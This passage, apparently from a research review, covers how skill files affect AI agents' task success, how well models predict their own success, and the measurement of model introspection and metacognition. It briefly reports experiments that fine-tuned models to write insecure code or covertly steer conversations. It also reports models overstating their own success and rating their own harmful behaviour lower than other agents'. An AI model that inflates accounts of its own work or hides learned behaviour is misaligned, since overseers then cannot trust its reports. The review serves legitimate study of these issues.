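| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that files help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training text. In one task, agents had to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without the file, they improvised with simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. With the file, which named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the exact functions for fitting it, they succeeded in 68.5%.

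The average gain probably overstates how much the files help with ordinary work, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and the chosen files scored 10.1 on the quality scale, far above the average for public files. The researchers also didn't test adding the same amount of unrelated text, so they can't say how much of the gain comes from the procedures themselves, though extra text alone could hardly explain a case like the flood task.

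With the files, success rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, which occurred on two tasks, one about scheduling exams and the other about network security. Each task had 54 runs with files and 54 without, so that drop is a difference of only four runs, which chance could easily produce. The transcripts still showed plausible causes. Some files called for a more complicated method than the task needed, some led the agent away from a simpler approach it would have taken unaided, and some required software the agent couldn't debug.

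Shorter guidance seemed to work better. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest documents gained 0.7 points. But these groups contain different tasks, and those that call for long documents may be harder to help with.

### Files written before the first attempt

SkillsBench also tests whether agents can write skill files themselves. One agent reads the task, inspects its environment and writes the files, but is told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then tries to solve it using only those files. Li and colleagues ran this test with three combinations of model and harness.

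| Model and harness | No files | Self-written files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written files therefore lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a milder result from an earlier version of SkillsBench, which found no average benefit from such files. That version had 86 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness, according to the survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026).

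A small audit of transcripts found several reasons for the poor results. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never mentioned the files in 10 of the 12 audited runs. In Claude Code, the agent could use up its run writing the files before it had solved anything. Agents that did follow a self-written file could repeat its mistakes. In a task about a 3D scan, the file listed the unit of measurement as millimetres, and the agents' answers differed from the expected answer by a factor of a thousand. The human-written file contained a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens the evidence from this case.

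The audit doesn't fully explain the drop. An unopened file shouldn't change the success rate, yet the rates for Codex and Gemini CLI fell by more than 11 points. Missing runs may account for about one point of the drop for Codex and three for Gemini CLI.

Even the clearest success did not produce a reusable skill. The task was to repair a web page that shifted as it loaded. The agent that wrote the file had access to the page, so it listed the exact components at fault and the order in which to fix them. The next agent solved the task, but the file would be useless for any other page.

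### Revising a file after it fails

An agent learns more about a task by trying it than by only reading about it. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much that experience helps on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, including SkillsBench. A model first wrote a skill file from the task's description, without seeing the environment. If an agent using the file failed, the model could revise the file up to five times, and a fresh agent tested each version.

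The SkillPlumber method is meant to separate bad instructions from good ones that the agent did not follow. In one example, a skill file includes an instruction to give the total of some orders in dollars. The agent sees that every order is in euros, decides that no conversion is necessary and fails the test. The instruction was right but easy to misread, so the revision adds that the conversion applies even when all the orders share one currency. A separate model finds such cases by labelling each instruction as followed, not followed or not relevant to the run.

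| Model | Solved without a file | Solved with the first file | Solved within five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73 | 71 | 134 |

The first files made almost no difference. The revised files seem to have helped much more, but some of the gain would have come from luck, because a task that failed at first got up to five more attempts. Tan and colleagues checked for this on the 87 SkillsBench tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 35 with its first files and 59 after revisions. When it tried every task five more times with the first files unchanged, it solved 48 at least once, so extra attempts could account for over half of the apparent gain.

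Fresh runs give a better estimate. On the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its first files, agents with the final revised files solved an average of 22 per run, compared with 7 for agents with the first files. SkillRevise, an earlier method, appeared to have fixed 17 of the 52 failures, but agents with its files solved an average of only 7.3 tasks in fresh runs, about the same as agents with unrevised files.

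Labelling the instructions helped somewhat. The revised files led to 22 solved tasks per run with the labels and 17 without them, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly ten tasks. The revised files also helped other models. With GPT-5.5's files, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 of the 52 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 18, about twice as many as they solved with their own first files.

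All these tests used the task that had supplied the feedback. That is a reasonable test for someone who repeats one job every week, but it doesn't show whether the agent has learned a skill that applies to many tasks.

### Using the lessons on new tasks

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 tasks in 30 families, each built around one procedure, such as checking the details of a request before sending it to a web service. An agent works through three tasks in a family, and a separate call to a language model uses the records and test results to write or revise skill files. The files are then frozen, and the agent attempts three harder tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, one includes a tempting shortcut, and one requires combining the skill with others.

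They compared the files with two controls. In one, the agent had no notes. In the other, it received condensed records of its earlier attempts in the same family, which nobody had turned into a procedure. The table shows average success on the harder tasks across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What the agent had | Success on the harder tasks |
|---|---|
| No notes | 34.7% |
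| Records of earlier attempts | 37.6% |
| Files written before any attempt | 32.1% |
| Files written after the first attempt and revised after failures | 32.1% |
| Files updated after every attempt | 35.1% |

Each row is based on 900 runs, so differences of up to about 4 points may be noise. No kind of self-written file clearly beat having no notes, and the unprocessed records did at least as well as any of them. Lei and colleagues conclude that models lose useful details when they condense experience into a procedure. When the researchers required the model to save more detail by adding scripts or reference documents with every update, the libraries grew, but success on the harder tasks did not reliably improve.

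The files often helped with the tasks they came from. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 48.9% of its learning tasks when it repeated them with the finished files, compared with 38.9% without notes. But on the harder tasks, the same files lowered its success rate from 37.8% to 32.2%. Writing skills down also didn't make them easier to combine. On the tasks that required several skills, the ten models averaged 22.0% without notes and 21.0% with files revised after failures.

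Human-written files did no better in this study, and those kept fixed lowered average success on the harder tasks by 2.4 points. Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in their files for the agents to fill from experience, so this result doesn't contradict SkillsBench.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with longer sequences. Agents worked through 100 tasks in a subject such as law or finance, roughly from easy to hard, and received feedback after each one. Some agents could also write and revise skill files. One control group kept the earlier tasks and feedback in context but could not write files, and another started every task from scratch.

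Agents scored higher when they had context and feedback from earlier work, but also writing up that experience as skills did not raise the average further. Across GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three subjects, agents that started afresh averaged 0.469 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with context and feedback averaged 0.585, and agents that also kept skill files averaged 0.582.

The results behind this average differed by type of task. Skill files did better than context alone in five of six comparisons on questions with one exact answer and tied in the sixth, but they did worse in five of six comparisons on open-ended questions. Guan and colleagues suggest that files help with fixed procedures and strict formats but can make an agent follow earlier solutions too closely when a task calls for something different. They also found that GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote more skills than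 GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

### Who supplies the feedback

The source of the feedback may matter as much as the attempts. Zhong and colleagues compared an agent that reviewed its own attempts with one that could question a teacher model, which could see the human-written skill files and gave hints without revealing them. They tested the resulting files by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve variants of 20 tasks. In the control conditions, Sonnet solved 10.2% of the variants with no file and 74.5% with a human-written file.

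When the researchers extended one test to four rounds, the agent that relied on its own reviews improved briefly and then got much worse. Its files covered no more of the necessary steps than before, and the solver drifted away from the correct procedure. With a teacher, the files kept improving. Similarly, models often revise single answers well once someone points out the fault.

This evidence is narrow because the extended test covered only three office tasks and one model. In the main experiment, where the agents had fewer rounds and six models wrote the files, the order was reversed, with files from self-review leading to 31.1% success and those from teacher feedback to 27.5%. On the same three office tasks in this experiment, the figures were 53.5% and 30.9%. The solver also ignored more of the teacher-guided files, so better content may have gone unused. External feedback may be necessary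 for steady improvement over many rounds, but in this study it gave no advantage over a few rounds.

### Before or after the attempt

These studies conflict partly because the skills were written at different times. Before an attempt, an agent can write down only what it already knows or can see. The same model often goes on to solve the task, so writing adds little information, but it can turn a guess into an instruction. After an attempt, the agent can use error messages and test results to correct the guess. Tan and colleagues' results fit this account, since the first files changed the number of tasks solved by at most five out of 207, and revision after failures had a much larger effect.

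But timing doesn't fully explain the results, because Lei and colleagues tested both kinds of file in one experiment and found a 32.1% success rate with each. The important difference seems to be that Tan and colleagues returned to the same task, while Lei and colleagues moved on to new ones. A lesson from a failed test may apply only to that task. For example, learning that a total must be in dollars helps an agent when it gets the same request again, but leads to a mistake if another customer wants euros.

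The results of Zhong and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the other findings. Files written before any attempt raised success from 10.2% to 30.4%, almost as much as files from self-review. One possible reason is that the writers could examine a sample of the task. Tan and colleagues gave the writer only a description, and its first files helped solve just two to four more of 50 task variants from the same benchmark. Zhong and colleagues had also selected tasks that an agent usually failed without help, so a bad file could not lower the success rate by much.

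Access to the task can't be enough, though, because the skill writers in SkillsBench had it too. Whether the solver uses the files may matter more. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the solver used 71% of the files written before any attempt, while most of the audited Codex and Gemini CLI runs in SkillsBench did not use theirs.

### Whether better models write better skills

Most of these studies can't separate skill at writing files from skill at solving tasks, because the same model does both. Zhong and colleagues separated the two by keeping the solver fixed and changing only the writer. The table shows the solver's average success across four ways of producing the files.

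| Model that wrote the files | Sonnet 4.6's success with them |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% |

The smallest model in each family wrote the least useful files, so ability at the underlying tasks probably helps up to a point. The largest models had no advantage over the middle ones, though a test with only 20 tasks could easily miss a modest difference. All six models were still far below the 74.5% that Sonnet reached with human-written files.

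Part of that gap may come from the form of the files. A third of the human-written skills included scripts, compared with about 1% or fewer of the model-written ones. The models' files also covered fewer than half of the key steps on average. Their success rates were about the same on the variant the models had seen as on the others, so the files were missing steps that every variant needed rather than fitting one example too closely.

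## What models can say about their own abilities

If a model could predict which tasks it would fail, it could load a skill file, request help or decline the task. The simplest way to test this ability is to have a model estimate its chance of success at a task, then attempt it.

### Predicting success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. They switched off extended reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve.

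Stronger models were not generally better at predicting their own success. In the Llama and GPT families, overconfidence showed no trend as general ability rose. In the Claude family, it fell steadily. Stronger Claude models also seemed better at telling tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't, though most Claude models were worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

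A second experiment attached money to the predictions. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. To maximise its average earnings, a model should accept whenever it puts its chances above 50%. An overconfident model puts most tasks above that line and accepts too many, and a model that accepts everything only breaks even, however well it can tell the tasks apart. Suppose instead that it accepts half the offers and succeeds on 60% of those. It then earns an average of 10 cents per offer:

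0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.10

A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer.

The models could see how their earlier jobs had turned out, but some learned more from this than others. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious, which let it profit from the limited foresight it already had, but it was no better at telling which tasks it would complete. Even then, every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, although it had failed about as often as it had succeeded. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the problem was the estimates.

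### Judging work in progress

Working on a task might reveal how hard it is. To test this, the same researchers gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 500 tasks repairing real software and asked for a new estimate of their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start. Reasoning models had no advantage.

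Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one copy of a model attempt 100 harder software tasks and other copies estimate its chance of success. Some copies saw only the task and the existing code, some saw part of the work, and some reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the program). The reviewers could read the code but not run tests.

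| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reviewing the patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |

Seeing the patch did not clearly help. For all three models, the copies that saw only the task told successes from failures slightly better than the reviewers did, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case where the patch failed, the copy that saw only the task had estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. The reviewer saw a plausible patch and estimated 82%.

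Copies that watched the work in progress usually became less confident as it went on, but their confidence fell about as much for successes as for failures. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, well below its true success rate. A model's estimates can therefore shift from too high to too low without becoming more informative.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered the average estimates by about 12 to 15 points, but they were still far too high. Sometimes the search found a real fault. For example, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that added a field to a book catalogue's search results. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would drop the field and gave the fix a 25% chance, and it did fail.

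For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on faulty ones. The prompt made the model more pessimistic but no better at spotting failures, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave better calibration. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on faulty ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. The larger drops on faulty patches suggest better judgement, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

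Reviewing a finished patch doesn't require self-knowledge, since any competent programmer could make the same judgement. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those from other models, but Gemini 3 Pro preferred GPT's patches to its own, and both models were overconfident about all of them.

### Describing a learned habit

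Models can also describe habits they picked up in training. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recounts experiments in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without ever describing it. Some models practised choosing gambles over guaranteed payments, while others practised writing code with security flaws or steering a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word. When the researchers asked the models about themselves, the models could describe what they had learned to do. A model trained on insecure code, for example, might answer "insecure" when asked which kind of code it writes.

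Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces this effect. Each layer of a network contains large tables of numbers that multiply the layer's input. Their smallest adapter keeps the original numbers in such a table fixed and adds the product of one new column and one new row, so a 4,000 by 4,000 table requires training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. This adapter can only shift the layer's output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. They also tried a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's activity without changing any weights.

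The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour in Gemma and Qwen models with 9 to 32 billion weights. For the smallest adapter, it shows the result from the best layer.

| Behaviour | Larger adapter, all layers | Smallest adapter, one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
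| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Such a small change makes elaborate self-examination seem unnecessary. One test question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A constant push towards risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk", without using any record of its past choices. There was also no sign of a general ability to describe itself. The vectors for risky choices and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and a vector from one setting produced the right description in the other only 10–22% of the time.

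The descriptions could still help someone check what a model had learned. But they describe its tendencies more than its abilities, and an outsider could reach the same conclusion by reading a few samples of its code.

### The test for privileged access

A model can describe itself correctly using only evidence that anyone could use. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone who looked at the thermometer. The paper therefore proposes that a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

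In the paper's own experiment, four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it, and no better than chance.

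Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned the idea into a general test, in which two models learn from the same evidence about one of them. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target, the test has four steps:

1. Llama answers many short questions, such as how to continue a sentence.
2. The researchers fine-tune Llama to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter.
3. They fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples about Llama.
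4. Both models predict Llama's answers on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

If the sentence begins "Near the summits of Mount", Llama might continue with "Fuji", and the correct prediction would be "u". The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning. If training examples were their only source of information, GPT-4o should do about as well as Llama, or better, since it was the stronger model.

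Llama correctly predicted its own behavior 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one model being better at prediction. A lack of examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower score on Llama either, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

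In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. The predictions evidently did not come only from facts about itself learned in the earlier training.

Before training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Even after training, they did no better than that guess on longer pieces of writing, such as when predicting whether a film review they wrote would be positive. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes these predictions by internally working out the start of its answer and then reading off the feature it was asked about, which would explain why the predictions fail for long answers.

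The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own response correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Self-knowledge or resemblance

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a serious objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Similar models give similar answers, and each model is most similar to itself. Llama may predict "u" because its training makes "Fuji" the most natural continuation. Another model with nearly the same training might predict Llama's answer just as well without access to Llama's internal state. Running the test in both directions doesn't answer this objection, because each model is still more similar to itself than to the other.

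To control for resemblance, the researchers compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. In one experiment, each model saw pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured how much more probable the model made one sentence than the other, then asked it which was better English. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

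A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. The correlations were also weak, at most 0.25, even though the models were good at both tasks. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result.

This evidence also has gaps. The models had no training in self-prediction, which Binder's team had found necessary. The near-twins also had such similar probabilities that self-knowledge would have been hard to detect. However, models also matched themselves no better than they matched less similar models once the analysis accounted for similarity.

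Song and colleagues suspect that models' descriptions of their learned habits also have a simpler explanation. Text on the internet may already link insecure code with statements about writing dangerous code, so training a model on insecure code could make it more likely to produce such statements.

### Conflicting results in 2026

The most extensive test of self-prediction is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026), which ran nine sets of behavioural tests on models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each set covers many situations, and the model predicts how often it will behave in a certain way in each one. In one set, for example, it predicts how often it will abandon a correct answer when the user objects, for each of a range of academic subjects. The score is the correlation (r) between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship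 and 0 is none.

| Information supplied | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situations | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's own record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (outside analyst with the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |

The outside analyst was always Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been better at reading records than the smaller models in the study. The other comparisons avoid this problem because the same model answers both questions. A model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its own behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself did. The average of other models' predictions about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own predictions did.

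Mentioning the model did raise or lower its estimates. When models had only a description, their estimates of their own harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. On tests of ability, models predicted higher scores for themselves, which fits the overconfidence in the coding studies.

The results on ability show why self-knowledge of skills is hard to detect. One of the nine sets measured accuracy in different academic subjects, and subject difficulty was largely the same across models. A given model's scores correlated at 0.83 with the average scores of other models, and only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was particular to one model. A model could therefore accurately list its strong and weak subjects by knowing only which subjects are generally hard for language models. For the same reason, this set could hardly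 have revealed any knowledge a model had of its individual strengths. Models with unusually different strengths would make a better test.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

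In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) collected surprising responses from models and tested what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually gives numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

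The researchers then trained models to predict whether a particular edit would change a response. To test whether models have privileged access to their own behavior, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen, then repeated this with examples about Llama. Training greatly improved Qwen's predictions about itself, but neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, did about as well.

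The positive result came in February 2026, when *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict the model's next decision. For example, the model might read a short description of a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the observer, then predicts what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two details. If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has removed a third of the observer's errors.

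Across 18 models, explanations reduced the observers' errors by between 11% and 37%. Some explanations were misleading. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

One test for privileged access replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had made the same decision. For the Qwen 3 models, their own explanations removed 34.2% of errors and the substitutes removed 31.2%. Across all five families, the models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage was smallest for Gemma 3, the only family that did not reason before answering. Access to earlier reasoning may therefore account for some of the advantage in the other families, but not all of it. Roughly nine-tenths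 of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the decision.

This advantage also has a less introspective explanation. Two doctors might both diagnose heart disease, one mainly because of the patient's age and the other because of the chest pain. Each doctor's explanation would predict that doctor's next diagnosis better than the other's would. But a doctor only needs to say what they believe matters in heart disease to give such an explanation, because the same beliefs produced the diagnosis. The substitute explanations came from models that might have weighed the details differently. Models from the same family would have been the best control for resemblance, but Mayne and colleagues excluded them.

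### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the four main tests. The advantages are on different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | What the model predicted or explained | Outside comparison | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | One feature of a short answer | Different model trained on similar evidence | 13 to 17 points of accuracy |
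| Mayne and colleagues | A yes-or-no decision about a short description | Explanation by a different model that made the same decision | 1.7 to 4.3 points of observers' errors removed |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change a surprising response | Different model trained on the same data | None found |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour across many situations | Outside analyst, or the same question about AI in general | None found |

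The clearest difference is in what the models had to predict. A model that starts to work out a one-word answer may already have the information it needs to report the word's second letter, but no single computation contains the rate at which the model would show some behavior across hundreds of situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is one reason training can teach a model to predict single answers but not broad tendencies. The randomNum example falls in between, because the model has to imagine a long answer to a different prompt, and models had already failed on long answers in 2024. Knowing one's skills is more like knowing a rate than a letter, so the strongest evidence for privileged access concerns a kind of self-knowledge that reveals little about skills.

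The studies may disagree partly because they differ in precision. In the February study, explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but only about 0.5 to 1.3 points of that depended on which model wrote them. The August study tested each model on about 1,400 to 1,500 claims, which gives a margin of error of up to about 4 points. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.5 to 1.3 points, though not one as large as the advantage in 2024.

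Model size may matter too. The August test used two small models, and in 2024 the weakest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of less than one point. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the much stronger models in the September study showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge. Belinda Li and colleagues also found privileged access in the same two small models on a narrower task, predicting whether an answer depended on a hint planted in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues, who note this result, suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that models may need more training data to show an advantage across a wider range of behaviour.

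### Noticing an inserted thought

Concept injection tests more directly whether a model has any access to its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activity as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text. He then added the difference back into the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the answer away. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in open models. At one setting, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections and never reported one when nothing had been injected. Before the training that turns it into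 an assistant, the same model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. These results are good evidence that some models can notice unusual internal activity, but a model could do that without knowing whether it can, for example, solve an equation.

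## Measuring self-knowledge apart from task performance

People who rely on a model's confidence want to know which of its answers to trust. A model's confidence can match its average accuracy without helping them decide. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Model B, adapted from an example in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), assigns 95% to every right answer and 60% to every wrong one.

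Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Model A's error is zero. Model B's answers at 95% confidence are all right, a gap of 5 points, and its answers at 60% are all wrong, a gap of 60 points. Its average error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 points, so it scores much worse. But someone with time to check only 20 answers could find all of Model B's mistakes by checking the ones at 60%, while the same effort would find about four of Model A's.

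Sensitivity therefore needs its own measure, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives its three right answers confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and its two wrong answers 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B scores a perfect 1.

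### Correcting for task performance

Lowering all of a model's confidence ratings by ten points changes its calibration but not its AUROC. However, Katyal and Fleming note that AUROC still changes with performance on the task itself. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain why in *How to measure metacognition*, using an extreme case. Someone who guesses throughout a two-choice test gets about half the answers right by luck, and even good self-knowledge can't help them tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones.

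Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, makes this limit exact. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, apply it to tasks such as saying whether the word "the" is missing from a sentence. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence. Over many sentences, the evidence forms one bell curve for altered sentences and another, equally wide, for intact ones. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d prime"):

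d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls altered. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d' of about 2.

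An ideal observer is most confident when the evidence is far from the cut-off between the two answers. It still makes some confident mistakes, because the curves overlap and a few altered sentences look very much like intact ones. The further apart the curves are, the rarer these mistakes become. For an ideal observer that favours neither answer, the theory gives these values:

| d' | Accuracy | Best possible AUROC |
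|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A model with a d' of 3 and an AUROC of 0.85 therefore fails to use some of its evidence, while one with a d' of 2 and an AUROC of 0.80 uses all of it.

Meta-d' measures self-knowledge on the same scale that d' uses for task performance. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's pattern of confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', so a model with a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1 has an M-ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers.

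This correction works only if the task has two possible answers and the evidence roughly forms the bell curves that the theory describes. Confidence must also rest on the same evidence as the answer, because a model that learns more before giving its rating can score above 1. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found that the ratio is still biased, rising somewhat when people tend to give high confidence ratings.

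Servajean and Servajean measured the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was missing a "the", whether it was positive or negative, and whether it came from speech or writing. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings reflected much, but never all, of the available evidence.

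The correction changed some conclusions. AUROC closely followed d' across models and tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5's AUROC differed from task to task, but its ratio did not differ significantly. DeepSeek had a lower ratio when judging positive and negative sentences than Mistral had when judging speech and writing, but a higher AUROC because its task was easier for it.

### Questions with many possible answers

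Most questions that people ask a model have more than two possible answers. Cacioli studied confidence on 8,000 factual questions of this kind. Four models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, answered every question at seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials in total. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer, so the models never had to state it.

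An earlier version of the study used the M-ratio, but Cacioli dropped it because an open question provides no two-choice decision from which to calculate d'. The earlier version had treated "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus, so d' and meta-d' both came from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced their ratio to be close to 1. The remaining differences from 1 mostly reflected the relative widths of the bell curves for right and wrong answers. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes avoiding the problem by turning multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones, but that changes the task.

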